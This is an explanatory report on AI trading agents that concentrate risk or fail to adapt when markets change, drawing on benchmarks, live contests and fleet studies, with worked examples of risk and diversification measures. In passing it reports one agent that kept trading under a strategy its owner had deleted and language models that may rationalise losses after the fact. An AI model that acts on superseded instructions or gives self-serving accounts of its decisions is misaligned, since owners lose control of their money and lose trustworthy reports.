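# AI trading agents that over-concentrate or fail to adapt when the market changes: causes, detection, review and shutdown

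## What a trading agent does, and what concentration and regime change mean

A trading agent is software that reads market data and decides by itself what to buy or sell, how much, and when. Quantitative funds have traded on fixed statistical rules for decades. Newer agents work out their own rules through reinforcement learning, a method of learning by trial and error. Since about 2022, researchers have also built agents on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. People set the goals and limits but rarely approve individual trades.

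Over-concentration and failure to adapt tend to occur together in trading agents. An over-concentrated agent puts most of the money on what is in effect one bet, even if the account lists many positions. An agent that fails to adapt keeps a bet after the market has turned, for example by holding shares throughout a long fall in prices.

### From data to order

Whatever technology it uses, a trading agent takes in data (prices, company accounts, news), makes a forecast, chooses a position size based on the forecast, sends an order, and later compares the outcome with the forecast. For example, an agent with $1 million might forecast that a $50 share will rise 2 per cent over the coming month, commit 5 per cent of its capital, and order 1,000 shares for $50,000. If the price a month later is $48, the position has lost $2,000, and the task in review is to work out whether the forecast was poor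 or merely unlucky.

Concentration usually arises when the agent decides how large each position should be. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, gives a simple sizing rule that divides a position's risk budget by the riskiness of the asset and caps the resulting weight at a fixed maximum. With a budget of 2 per cent and an asset whose price typically swings by 20 per cent a year, the weight is 10 per cent; if the swings double, the weight halves. But the rule is applied to each position separately, so ten positions can all satisfy it and still rise and fall together. More elaborate risk models, which the survey also describes, factor in how closely a new position moves with existing ones.

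Researchers have worked much more on forecasting than on deciding how large each position should be. *Agentic Quantitative Trading* (Hua, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into five stages: factor mining (the search for variables that predict returns), signal discovery (forecasts and buy-or-sell judgements), portfolio construction, order execution and risk management. It compares 20 trading systems that use language models. Signal discovery is a core function in all 20, risk management in nine, portfolio construction in eight, factor mining in four and execution in three. Only two systems have all five. These are research systems that Hua and colleagues chose for review, so the counts may not hold for the systems that funds use.

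### Three kinds of agent

A language-model agent receives prices, news and company reports, reasons through them in words, and returns a decision with an amount. The model's weights, the billions of numbers set in training, stay fixed after deployment, and so do the operator's standing instructions until somebody edits them. The rest of the model's input changes and includes the day's news and often a memory of earlier trades. FinAgent, one of the systems in the survey by Xia and colleagues, retrieves past trading episodes that resemble the present and puts them into the prompt. The model learns from this material only while it is in the prompt, because the weights don't change. An operator can also change the weights by training the model further on new examples, but this produces a new version that needs its own testing.

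The second kind is a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The software tries out actions in past or simulated markets, receives a numerical reward after each one (typically profit minus a penalty for risk), and adjusts its weights to raise the total reward. The resulting policy is a function from what the agent observes to what it does. *PPO-HRAP* (2026) gives examples of what a policy needs to observe: the market's trend and volatility, and the portfolio's own weights, cash and accumulated loss. The policy needs to observe the portfolio because each trade changes the starting position for the next. The design in that paper also separates the decision about which way to tilt the portfolio from the decision about how much risk to take. It then blends the action that the policy proposes with a target calculated from trend and stress indicators.

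*Portfolio Reinforcement Learning with Scenario-Context Rollout* (2026) models portfolio allocation as a Markov decision process, a series of states, actions and rewards in which the odds of the next state depend on the present state and action. Training teaches the policy to act well under the odds in its training data. The policy normally stays fixed after deployment, so it keeps responding to a given input in the same way, which may be wrong once the market's odds change. *Regime-Aware Portfolio Management via Retrieval-Augmented LLM-Guided Expert Switching* (2026) points out that a single policy can go on exploiting relationships that no longer exist. Some designers train several policies and switch between them, but the switching mechanism may keep an unsuitable policy if it reacts slowly or change policies for no reason if it reacts fast.

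A strategy selector, the third kind, doesn't have to forecast prices. It divides money among a menu of strategies, such as "buy what has risen most over six months" or "buy shares that are cheap relative to profits", usually based on their past results. Only the division of the money changes, not the strategies' rules or the formula that ranks them. ContestTrade, which Hua and colleagues review, applies the same idea to language-model agents and gives more influence to those with better records. A selector can only choose from its menu, so if every strategy on it needs rising prices, moving money between them won't protect the account when prices fall unless the menu also includes cash.

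The kinds mix in practice (FLAG-Trader, for instance, trains a language model by reinforcement learning), and for language-model systems Hua and colleagues offer a finer classification with three dimensions:

- Architecture is the arrangement of the parts: a fixed sequence, a loop that returns results to earlier steps, a manager that approves decisions, or an orchestrator that determines which part runs next. Any of these can reserve some decisions for a person.
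- Coordination is the way in which several outputs become one decision. One agent may hand its output straight to the next, or the system may merge the outputs, stage a debate, select by ranking, or use a gate that blocks whatever breaks a rule.
- Adaptation covers what changes over time: stored memories, written reflections on past trades, performance figures or rewards that go back to the agent, or a strategy adjusted to the state of the market.

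Of the 17 systems with more than one agent, 15 merge the agents' outputs and two have an explicit gate. The comparison lists a mechanism that responds to market conditions for six of the 20 systems. Performance feedback is a weak substitute for such a mechanism. Hua and colleagues note that poorer results may reflect a change in the market's style rather than a loss of predictive ability, and an agent cannot tell which has happened from profit figures alone.

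### The example account and the terms of risk

The example throughout is an imaginary $1 million account. A strategy selector runs the account, which has $100,000 in each of ten strategies. Its volatility is 20 per cent a year and its beta is 1.3.

Being long means owning something and gaining when its price rises, so a $100,000 long position earns $5,000 on a 5 per cent rise. Being short means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less, so a $100,000 short position earns $5,000 on a 5 per cent fall and loses $5,000 on a 5 per cent rise. Exposure is the size of the positions as a share of the account's capital. An account with $1 million of capital, $600,000 of it in shares and the rest in cash, has an exposure of 60 per cent. Leverage means borrowing money to hold more than the capital alone could buy. If the same account held $1.5 million of shares, its leverage would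 be 1.5, and a 10 per cent fall would cost it $150,000, or 15 per cent of its capital.

Volatility is the standard deviation of returns, which measures how widely they scatter around their average. If volatility is 20 per cent a year, returns fall within 20 percentage points of the average in roughly two years out of three. Daily volatility is the annual figure divided by the square root of the number of trading days in a year, which is about 252. That gives about 1.3 per cent, or $12,600 on a $1 million account. The Sharpe ratio is the return above what safe government bills pay, divided by volatility. If the account earns 12 per cent in a year when bills pay 4, its Sharpe ratio is 8 divided by 20, or 0.4. Drawdown is the fall from the account's highest value so far. An account that grows from $1 million to $1.2 million and then drops to $900,000 is in a drawdown of 25 per cent, although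 it is only 10 per cent below its starting value.

Beta is how far a portfolio moves, on average, when the whole market moves by one per cent. With a beta of 1.3, the example account loses about $130,000 when the market falls 10 per cent. Beta also shows how much of the account's volatility comes from the market. If the market's own volatility is 15 per cent, it contributes 1.3 times 15, or 19.5 per cent, to the account's 20 per cent. Volatilities don't add up but their squares, called variances, do, so the market's share of the account's variance is 19.5 squared divided by 20 squared, or about 95 per cent. On these figures, nearly all of the risk in the ten strategies comes from their shared exposure to the market, even if their names and rules differ.

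### Bull markets, bear markets and regimes

By convention, a bull market is a rise of 20 per cent or more in a broad share index over at least two months, and a bear market is an equivalent fall. According to an article in The Conversation, many analysts called the 34 per cent fall of March 2020 a bear market even though it took only weeks. Between February and April 2025 the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, fell 18.9 per cent, just short of the threshold. The convention is also too slow to serve as an alarm, because the example account has lost about 26 per cent by the time a fall qualifies.

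A regime is a period in which returns, volatility and correlations follow roughly stable patterns, and a regime shift is a change from one such period to another. *How do Regimes Affect Asset Allocation?* (Ang and Bekaert, 2003) fits a two-regime model to share returns in developed markets from 1975 to 2000. In the normal regime, the world market earned 0.90 per cent a month above the risk-free rate, with a monthly volatility of 2.81 per cent. In the bear regime, it earned 0.13 per cent (an imprecise estimate), with a volatility of 5.04 per cent, and correlations between markets were about 20 per cent higher on average. Under the model, the same share portfolio, chosen without regard to regimes, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.619 in the normal regime and 0.129 in the bear regime.

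Correlations between shares rise when the market becomes more volatile, because each share's return is part market movement and part its own news, and the market part then accounts for more of the total. If two shares each have a beta of 1 and 20 per cent volatility from their own news, their correlation is 0.36 when market volatility is 15 per cent and 0.69 when it is 30 per cent, even though nothing about the two companies has changed. *From sectorial coarse graining to extreme coarse graining* (2025) reports that average correlations among S&P 500 shares were highest around crashes, including those of 2020 and 2022. In *Lower spectrum of financial correlation matrices* (2026), ten portfolios, one for each sector of the American market, behaved like only about three independent investments during market distress. An account with ten strategies can lose diversification in the same way without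 making any trades.

The correlation between two kinds of asset can even change sign. *Dynamic Tracking Error and the Total Portfolio Approach* (2026) reports that the correlation between American shares and bonds averaged about -0.11 from 2003 to 2026, so bonds tended to cushion losses on shares. In 2022, when the Federal Reserve raised interest rates and both shares and bonds fell, the correlation reached +0.52. If an agent had learned to hold bonds as protection, they would have added to its losses that year.

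Regimes do not correspond exactly to bull and bear markets. In *Regime Changes and Financial Markets*, Ang and Timmermann (2011) estimated two regimes from S&P 500 returns and found that they were distinguished mainly by volatility; the data could not establish that average returns differed. One high-volatility period, from 1997 to 2003, included both the boom in internet shares and the crash that followed. They also distinguish regimes that recur, such as recessions, from one-off changes in technology or law. An agent can learn recurring regimes from historical data, which contains no earlier examples of a one-off change.

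### How the two failures compound

Suppose the market rises 25 per cent in a year and the selector fills the account with the ten best performers from a larger pool. A strategy with a beta of 1.3 gains about 32 per cent from the market alone, without any skill, and ranks far above a strategy that earns a steady 8 per cent in any market. The selector therefore favours strategies that need rising prices, and each new ranking brings in more of them. Hua and colleagues warn that repeated ranking may favour the same agents and reduce diversity. If the market then falls 20 per cent, all ten strategies lose money together and the account is down about $260,000. The selector keeps the same ten because the results it ranks still include months of the rise, so if the fall continues, the account takes the next loss with its positions still at full size.

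### Telling these failures from faults, fraud and bad luck

The size of a loss does not show what caused it. If the market drops 10 per cent and the example account drops 13, beta explains the whole loss, with no coding fault or deception involved. An owner who believed the account ran ten independent strategies learns that they amounted to a single bet on the market. If the account loses 13 per cent in a month when the market is flat, the loss has another cause. Xia and colleagues describe reviews that separate market risk, which affects all assets, from events at a single company and from errors in the model. They add that a language model may rationalise a loss afterwards, so every claim in its explanation needs support from logs that nobody can alter.

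| Cause | What the records show | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Over-concentration | Orders follow the rules; most strategies lose on the same days | Cut exposure and rework the allocation |
| Failure to adapt | Orders follow the rules; the forecasts or rankings rest on conditions that have ended | Hold back new positions and review the strategy |
| Software fault | Orders depart from the rules, such as a duplicate order or one based on an old price | Halt trading, check positions with the broker, repair the code |
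| Fraud | The account's records disagree with the broker's, or someone has altered them | Secure the evidence, withdraw access, bring in lawyers and the regulator |
| Bad luck | Orders follow the rules; the loss lies within the range stated beforehand | Carry on, with the limits unchanged |

Bad luck is the hardest of these to tell from failure to adapt, because in both cases the software does what its designers intended. If the example account earns 12 per cent in an average year and has a volatility of 20 per cent, it should lose 8 per cent or more in about one year out of six, and such a year is no reason to stop the agent. A loss of 28 per cent or more should happen about once in 44 years. Both figures assume that volatility is still 20 per cent, and a regime shift can make that assumption false.

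## How trading agents have performed when markets turned

Language-model trading agents have often earned less than an investor who bought the same assets and held them. Two tests separate falling from rising share markets, and in both the agents earned less than this investor when the market fell. Only one of the tests covers more than about six months. It is harder to establish why the agents did worse, because an agent can do badly in a falling market by holding too much, trading on the wrong days, or losing money to trading costs. Each problem calls for a different response from the person in charge.

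### Two decades of American shares

Li, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, built a framework called FINSABER and backtested two language-model agents, FinAgent and FinMem, on American share prices from 2004 to 2024. A backtest simulates a strategy on historical prices. FinMem keeps news and earlier decisions in a layered memory.

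Earlier studies had tested both agents on five or six well-known shares for six months. Choosing companies that are well known today leaves out those that failed, which makes any strategy that buys shares look better than it is. For each year of their test, Li and colleagues therefore started from the companies in the S&P 500 at the time, including those that were later delisted. They picked shares by fixed methods, such as drawing five at random or taking those that had risen most, and had the agents trade them for a year. The agents could buy, hold and sell but could not go short. They traded each share separately, and Li and colleagues averaged the results, so the test cannot show how concentrated an agent would make a whole portfolio.

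The FinMem paper reported a gain of 23.3 per cent on Microsoft shares between October 2022 and April 2023. Li and colleagues could not reproduce that gain when they reran the agent over the same six months. It gained 12.8 per cent with OpenAI's GPT-4o and lost 7.1 per cent with the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Holding the shares over the same period earned 21.2 per cent.

Over the full two decades, with shares drawn at random, buy-and-hold had an average Sharpe ratio of 0.32, compared with 0.09 for FinAgent and -0.25 for FinMem. FinAgent earned the highest average annual return of any method, 14.0 per cent, on shares that had already risen strongly. But its average Sharpe ratio on those shares was only 0.10, compared with 0.38 for buy-and-hold, even though its average volatility was lower. A few large gains probably lifted its average return.

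To compare market conditions, Li and colleagues classify a year as bull if the S&P 500 rose by at least 20 per cent between the first and last trading days, bear if it fell by at least 20 per cent, and sideways otherwise.

| Strategy | Sharpe ratio, bull years | Sharpe ratio, bear years | Average maximum drawdown, all years, random shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy-and-hold | 0.61 | -0.28 | 35.1% |
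| FinAgent | 0.12 | -0.38 | 28.1% |
| FinMem | -0.19 | -0.97 | 24.2% |

The only year that counts as a bear year is 2008. The S&P 500 fell 19.95 per cent in 2022, from 4,796.56 on 3 January to 3,839.50 on 30 December, so that year just misses the 20 per cent threshold and counts as sideways. The bear-market column therefore describes how the agents traded many different shares in a single crisis. Because shares fall together in a crisis, the results amount to far fewer independent trials than there are shares.

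### Whether the agents held too much in 2008

Li and colleagues conclude that the agents are too cautious in bull markets and too aggressive in bear markets. The evidence for excess caution is reasonably good. FinAgent's beta was 0.76 on shares with strong recent gains and 0.35 on shares with low volatility, while FinMem's was 0.52 and 0.20.

The claim about aggression rests mainly on the Sharpe ratio, which cannot support it. Suppose an account loses 37 per cent in a year when government bills pay 3 per cent, and its volatility is 40 per cent. Its Sharpe ratio is -40 divided by 40, or -1. An account that kept half its capital in bills all year would have lost 17 per cent with half the volatility, so its Sharpe ratio would also have been -1. FINSABER's formula counts a day out of the market as a return of zero, while the Sharpe ratio still deducts the bill rate, so the half-invested account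 would lose 18.5 per cent and score about -1.08, slightly worse than the fully invested one. A similar pattern appears in the results for random shares, where a trend-following rule had the shallowest average drawdown of all 15 methods, 8.6 per cent, but also the lowest average Sharpe ratio, -0.39.

Other figures suggest that the agents did not take on excess exposure. The betas are well below 1, and both agents had smaller average drawdowns than buy-and-hold. These are averages over all years, so an agent could still have held more than usual in 2008, and the published results don't include the daily positions needed to check. In a plot by Li and colleagues, FinMem's account in Deere, the tractor maker, falls by nearly 75 per cent during the crisis, while the S&P 500 falls by about 50 per cent. A single share often falls further than the index in a crash, and the plot doesn't show Deere's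 own share price, so the gap may be due more to the share than to the agent.

Bad timing and trading costs explain FinMem's -0.97 at least as well. Relative to account size, FinMem spent five to nine times as much on commissions as FinAgent. Li and colleagues also estimated each agent's alpha, the part of its return that market exposure does not explain. FinMem's was between -1.0 and -1.3 per cent, and FinAgent's was between -0.2 and +6.6 per cent. None of these estimates was statistically distinguishable from zero. Even the +6.6 per cent had a p-value of 0.35, so an agent with no skill would produce a figure at least that far from zero about one time in three.

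Li and colleagues write that FinAgent halved the bear-market shortfall relative to buy-and-hold, but on the paper's own figures it did worse than buy-and-hold, at -0.38 against -0.28. The claim is closer to correct as a comparison with FinMem. The settings they list for FinAgent also include the trader preference "aggressive_trader", so if the agent took too much risk, it may have been following its instructions.

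### Models that remember past prices

Both agents ran on models whose training finished long after 2008, so their training data may have included how the crisis went. In *STOCKBENCH*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) checked for this kind of memory by asking OpenAI's GPT-5, with search turned off, about Apple's share price in 2021, and it described the trend correctly. An operator can limit a simulated agent to news published before each trade, but this doesn't remove what the model learned in training.

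Researchers rarely deal with the problem. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, reviewed 18 studies of language models in trading. The model's memory of past markets was a relevant concern in 16 of them, and 11 of those disclosed nothing about it. The usual remedies are imperfect. Removing company names leaves clues that let a model recognise the episode. A model that fails to recall a price when asked may still use that knowledge when it trades. Training a model only on text written before the test period would work if the text is reliably dated, but requires a new model for each period.

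The remaining option is to test a model only on dates after its training ended. The model cannot have memorized those outcomes, but this excludes most of the bear markets on record, including 2008 and 2020, and leaves only the past few months of market data. A fall in performance is also hard to interpret, because the model can no longer use memorized outcomes and the market has changed at the same time.

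Li and colleagues argue that memory can only have helped their agents, so the poor results are still valid. That is probably right, though memory could also mislead an agent. A model that has memorized a company's long-run success might hold its shares through a crash, when a forecaster without hindsight would have sold.

Test periods are short even where memory isn't a concern. Of the ten studies in the review that used real prices and gave complete dates, eight never tested continuously for a full year. Xu and colleagues say in their text that only four studies gave separate results for at least two market periods, but they count six in their summary table.

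### A falling and a rising market in 2025

Chen and colleagues designed StockBench to avoid the memory problem. They gave 13 language models $100,000 each and let them trade shares in 20 large American companies once a day from 3 March to 30 June 2025, after most of the models' training data ended. Each model ran three times. They compared the results with a portfolio that was split equally among the 20 shares on the first day and then left unchanged.

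Over those four months, which included the sharp fall of April and the recovery, the passive investor earned 0.4 per cent and had a maximum drawdown of 15.2 per cent. Eight of the 13 models earned more, up to 2.5 per cent, and all 13 had smaller drawdowns, between 11.2 and 14.9 per cent. The smaller drawdowns may not show that agents can limit losses, because each agent began with only cash while the passive investor was fully invested from the first day. Any agent that bought gradually would have had less to lose when prices fell in April. The simulation also charged no trading costs.

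Chen and colleagues then tested the agents separately in a falling market (January to April 2025) and a rising one (May to August 2025). Every agent trailed the passive investor in the falling market and beat it in the rising one. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B went from last place to first, while Kimi-K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, moved little in the ranking. An agent's recent ranking can therefore be a poor guide to how it will rank when the market changes. Xu and colleagues found conflicting dates for these additional periods in the paper, so they could not rule out that some models had been trained on data from them.

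StockBench and FINSABER report similar results for falling markets. Their results differ for rising markets, where FINSABER found agents too cautious to keep up. This difference may be due to the models used, the shares traded or the length of the test.

Agent Market Arena, a live trial with simulated money, muddies the picture further. Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *When Agents Trade*, ran four agent designs on each of five language models in August and September 2025. The agents traded two shares and two cryptocurrencies and could go short. Qian and colleagues did not split the results by market direction, but the assets themselves moved very differently:

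- Tesla shares rose 46.9 per cent, and none of the 20 combinations of design and model earned as much.
- Shares in BioMarin, a drug company, fell 6.9 per cent, and 16 of the 20 combinations did better than that.

In this trial, the agents did best relative to buy-and-hold on the asset that fell, the opposite of the StockBench result. Being able to go short probably helped.

The most instructive case is HedgeFundAgent, in which 16 sub-agents, some modelled on famous investors, pass their views to two managers. Qian and colleagues describe it as persistently short even though market sentiment was mostly optimistic. It lost 29.2 per cent on Tesla. Its maximum drawdown was also 29.2 per cent, so the account never fell lower than where it finished. The agent failed to adapt to a rising market and kept a losing bet for two months. The result was identical to two decimal places with all five language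 models. Either the design fixed the bet regardless of the model, or something went wrong in the experiment. Xu and colleagues give the identical results as a reason for caution. If the figures are right, using a better model would not have prevented the loss.

### Contests with real money

Alpha Arena, run by the start-up Nof1, is the best-known public contest between trading models. Its first season gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrencies. According to Datawallet's *Alpha Arena (Nof1 AI) Explained*, they traded perpetual contracts, which follow an asset's price without an expiry date and allow leverage. *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*, from the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog, reported that four of the six models had lost money when the season ended on 3 November 2025. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max finished with $12,231 and DeepSeek with $10,489. ForkLog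 later reported that the other four finished with between $4,126 and $5,799. Together the six accounts lost almost 30 per cent.

DeepSeek was up 46 per cent at one point in the season, according to Datawallet, but finished up 5 per cent, a drawdown of at least 28 per cent. The final balances don't show how much of the swing came from leverage and how much from holding a position after prices had turned.

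Nof1 moved to American shares in late November 2025. Eight models each received $10,000 for each of four contests. After two weeks of trading technology shares, the combined portfolio had lost about a third of its capital, or more than $100,000 of the $320,000, according to Bloomberg's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* (May 2026). Only six of the 32 results were profitable.

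These losses are weak evidence of how agents perform in bear markets. Without the market's return over the same two weeks, we can't tell how much of the one-third loss came from falling prices. The contest rules also account for some of it. One contest required high leverage in every trade, as ForkLog explained when the round began. In another, the models were told to focus on preserving capital. The published total combines the results of all the contests.

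The contests are more informative about how differently models behave under the same instructions. In the contest that let models see their rivals' results, Grok 4.20 made 158 trades and had the best result of the round, while Qwen made 1,418 trades under the same prompt. Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, told Bloomberg that Claude mostly favored long positions, Gemini would take short positions and Qwen would use a lot of leverage. These differences seem to conflict with Agent Market Arena, where Qian and colleagues found that an agent's design mattered more than its model. One possible reason is that elaborate designs give the model less influence over trades. An operator who changes the model in a simple agent should expect the account's direction and leverage to change, even if the prompt stays the same.

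Other contests have had similar results. The blog Flat Circle tracked 11 of them, and Bloomberg reports that the median model made money in only two. The blog's author, Jim Moran, considers most of the experiments too short and noisy to support firm conclusions.

### Two large fleets in 2026

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed record of trading agents at work. It comes from DX Research Group, a laboratory that runs agents for the public, and its findings are unflattering to the laboratory's own products. The paper describes two fleets. In the later one, DXAP, roughly 100 agents at a time traded perpetual contracts from June to August 2026. Users set them up with written strategies and sliders for risk, trade size and frequency. Most accounts traded simulated money at live prices.

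The fleet won 41 per cent of its completed trades, against 50 per cent for a sample of individual traders on the same exchange. That comparison covers only four days in August and 353 of the agents' trades. Over a week, 15 per cent of the agents' accounts made a profit, compared with 53 per cent of the individuals'. The individuals came from the exchange's leaderboard, which may favour successful traders. About 78 per cent of the agents' new positions were long, against 60 per cent of the individuals'.

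The clearest failure to adapt was that the agents typically used the same leverage however volatile the market was. Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 closed positions into six equal groups by the asset's volatility over the previous 24 hours, and median leverage was 5 in every group. At that leverage, a trader deposits a fifth of the position's value, and a price move of about 20 per cent against the position wipes out the deposit. In the calmest group, volatility was 0.31 per cent an hour, or about 1.5 per cent a day, so a 20 per cent move was 13 times a typical day's. In the most volatile group, it was 1.75 per cent an hour, or 8.6 per cent a day, so a 20 per cent move was little more than twice a typical day's. Sizing positions in inverse proportion to volatility would have made them more than four-fifths smaller in the most volatile group than in the calmest. Instead, the agents' median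 position was $5,000 in the most volatile group and $3,500 in the calmest.

An agent that ignores volatility will use the same leverage in a crisis as in a calm market. In the simulation, the median position lost 0.11 per cent in the calmest group and 0.98 per cent in the most volatile. The share of positions that ended in liquidation, when the exchange closes a position because its deposit is nearly gone, rose from 0.7 to 4.3 per cent. Real accounts would have fared worse, because the simulation had looser liquidation rules than the real exchange.

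Much of this came from the owners' settings. The risk slider strongly predicted leverage, and agents largely followed any figure an owner named in the written strategy. Liquidations were concentrated among agents that followed price momentum and had the highest trading frequency setting. These agents held about 11 per cent of the positions but suffered 62 per cent of the liquidations. Momentum agents with lower frequency settings had no liquidations in 411 positions.

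Several other findings bear on how agents come to hold similar bets and keep them too long:

- The agents' screen listed the top three gainers, the top three losers and the three most traded assets. These accounted for 46.5 per cent of new positions, against the 8.9 per cent that random choice would give. The third-ranked gainer, which was on the screen, attracted 1.75 times as many purchases as the fourth, which wasn't.
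- About 43 per cent of positions were ahead by at least 3 per cent at some point in their first 24 hours. Nearly half of those closed at a loss.
- One agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that its owner had deleted. It was still citing the old text three weeks later.

Barton and colleagues recalculated past trades as if every position had carried an automatic order to sell at a 2 per cent loss or a 4 per cent gain. The orders would have improved the average result by 0.39 percentage points per position, mostly by preventing liquidations, but the fleet would still have lost money.

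The laboratory's earlier fleet, DX Terminal Pro, shows how separate accounts can end up making the same bet. In February and March 2026, 3,505 accounts, all running the same Qwen model, traded 12 memecoins (cryptocurrencies whose prices depend mostly on internet popularity) with real money. On 1 March, 1,544 of them bought the same coin within an hour. The average overlap between two accounts' holdings (the number of coins both held divided by the number either held) rose from 0.30 to 0.47 over three weeks, partly because the rules periodically eliminated the weakest coin and left fewer to choose from. The median account ended with about half its starting value, and 16 per cent made a profit.

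DX Research Group also tested whether newer models decide better. In June 2026 it replayed 416 situations from the live fleet to three current models, among them Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Alibaba's Qwen3.7-plus, and measured how far each choice fell short of the best available result. The average shortfalls were between 2.63 and 2.64 per cent, too close to tell the models apart. The models did differ in consistency. When Barton and colleagues repeated the same situation and required a trade, Claude changed its choice in 35 per cent of cases and two Qwen models changed theirs in 90 to 95 per cent, but this had no measurable effect on results. The replay drew on only seven days of trading, so it shows only that a better model did not help during that week. None of the trials followed a 2026 model through a long fall in share prices.

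### Overtrading, excess caution and simple rules

Agents often traded heavily, as FinMem's commissions and Qwen's 1,418 trades show. Trading costs can take much of a small advantage. Xu and colleagues cite a reproduction of TradingAgents, a multi-agent system, in which costs cut the one-year Sharpe ratio from 0.43 to 0.22. In the DXAP fleet, positions held for more than a day had a median gain of 0.23 per cent, while those closed within an hour had a median loss of 0.15 per cent. But fees explain only part of that fleet's losses. At the common fee rate that Barton and colleagues applied, it had lost $217,000 by late July, and without fees it would still have lost $148,000.

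Some agents err towards caution. The Los Angeles Times' *AI day traders seemed like the future. Then the losses started* describes how Jake Nesler, a software engineer, gave a Claude-based agent $100,000 of imaginary money. The agent kept choosing large, established companies, and Nesler repeatedly overrode it to get riskier trades. It then gained about 7 per cent in 30 days, against 4.5 per cent for the S&P 500, with drawdowns of up to 22 per cent. This is weak evidence because it is one person's account, but it fits the DXAP sliders and FinAgent's "aggressive" setting. Reviewers investigating an oversized bet should check the owner's instructions before blaming the model.

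Simple methods held up better than language models in FINSABER. Three of them had positive average Sharpe ratios in bull, bear and sideways years: ARIMA, a standard statistical forecast that extrapolates from recent price changes; Turn of the Month, which holds shares only for about a week and a half around the end of each month; and ATR Band, which trades when a price leaves its recent range. Li and colleagues did not tune any of them for each period. Reinforcement-learning policies ranked between the simple methods and the language models. Some limited losses in the bear year, while the performance of others swung with volatility. With only one bear year and 15 methods in the main comparison, one or two may have come out ahead by luck. None of the active methods, including those that did well in the bear year, matched buy-and-hold in bull years.

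The strongest recent result in favour of an agent system owes little to a language model. *Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a simulated account gained 34.5 per cent between 11 March and 28 August 2026, when a fund tracking the S&P 500 gained 14.4 per cent. The account had a larger maximum drawdown than the fund, and in a rising market a beta of about 2.4 would produce the same return without any skill. The account also ran on the system's fixed fallback rules, and the language-model versions traded only in later replays of the same period. In those replays, a version that changed its cash reserve according to its view of the market had similar returns to one that always kept the same amount in cash.

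## Measuring how concentrated an agent's risk is

The number of positions in an account is a poor guide to how many independent risks it carries. According to *Risk reduction and Diversification within Markowitz's Mean-Variance Model* (2016), counting positions is an adequate measure only when their returns are statistically interchangeable or when the investor has no useful information about them. The supervisor of a trading agent usually has return histories, which allow a better measure. The supervisor first measures the weight of each position, then the weight of each strategy and the factors that strategies share, and finally recalculates for a stressed market. Each stage can reveal concentration that the previous one missed.

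### Weights by position and by strategy

The Herfindahl index is the sum of the squared weights. Twenty equal positions have an index of 20 times 0.05 squared, or 0.05. If one position takes half the money and ten others take 5 per cent each, the index is 0.275. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal positions that would be just as concentrated, which is 20 in the first case and only 3.6 in the second. (Some authors use the name Herfindahl index for this second number, so it is worth checking whether high or low means concentrated.)

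The index should cover the combined holdings of all the strategies. Suppose six of the ten strategies in the example account each put a fifth of their money into the same chipmaker. Each strategy's report shows a $20,000 position, or 2 per cent of the account, but the account has $120,000 in one company. An operator with many agents should also add up positions across accounts. In the memecoin fleet that Barton and colleagues studied, 1,544 accounts bought the same coin within an hour, which no single account's index would have shown.

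Cash lowers the index if the weights are shares of total capital, which makes the account look more diversified than it is. If an account keeps half its capital in cash and spreads the rest over ten equal positions, each position is 5 per cent of capital and the index is 0.025, equivalent to 40 equal positions. The weights should therefore be shares of the invested money, with exposure reported separately. If the account has short positions, the divisor should be the total size of all positions, long and short, because the net amount can be close to zero.

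The example account has $100,000 in each of its ten strategies, so its index by strategy is 0.1, the lowest possible for ten. The account would pass any test based on weights, but weights don't show whether the strategies rise and fall together.

### From ten strategies to 1.2 bets

Suppose an account divides its money equally among N strategies that all have the same volatility, and every pair has the correlation r. The variance of the account is then the variance of one strategy multiplied by (1 + (N − 1)r)/N. If the strategies were independent, r would be zero and the multiplier would be 1/N. The effective number of bets is the number of independent strategies that would give the same variance as the correlated ones:

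effective number of bets = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

*How to quantify the influence of correlations on investment diversification* (Medo, Yeung and Zhang, 2008) derives this formula and calls the result the effective portfolio size. If the ten strategies in the example account have a correlation of 0.8, they amount to 10 divided by 8.2, or about 1.2 bets.

For the account to have a volatility of 20 per cent, each strategy must have a volatility of about 22 per cent. If the ten strategies were independent, the account's volatility would be only 7 per cent. With an average return of 12 per cent, the account would then return 5 per cent or less in one year in six. At 20 per cent volatility, it would lose 8 per cent or more in one year in six.

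Adding more strategies of the same kind barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r.

| Correlation between strategies | Effective bets, 10 strategies | Effective bets, 100 strategies | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

Dividing the average variance of the strategies by the variance of the account also gives an effective number of bets, without the need to estimate correlations. Medo and colleagues tried both methods on the 30 shares in the Dow Jones Industrial Average from April 2004 to December 2007. The average correlation was 0.32, so the formula gave 2.9 effective shares, while the ratio of variances gave 3.3. *The lexical ratio* (2024) describes another common measure, the diversification ratio, which is the average volatility of the holdings divided by the volatility of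 the portfolio. Under the formula's assumptions, the square of this ratio equals the effective number of bets.

### When the simple formula misleads

An average correlation can obscure which strategies in an account move together. Suppose nine of ten strategies are near-copies, with correlations of 0.95, and the tenth is independent of them. The average correlation is 0.76, and the formula gives 1.3 bets. That is correct for equal weights, but putting half the money in the independent strategy would raise the number to about two. Medo and colleagues found that equal weighting also used only part of the available diversification in real shares. When the number of bets is low, it may therefore make sense to change the weights before changing the strategies.

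The full set of correlations used to find those weights is hard to estimate when there are many strategies. Ten strategies have 45 pairwise correlations, but 100 have 4,950, and a year of daily returns is too little data to estimate that many reliably. The correlations may also be out of date. If a strategy held bonds for most of the past year and holds shares now, its past returns are a poor guide to how it will move relative to the others. The supervisor can avoid this problem by calculating what today's holdings would have returned on each past day and using those returns to estimate the correlations.

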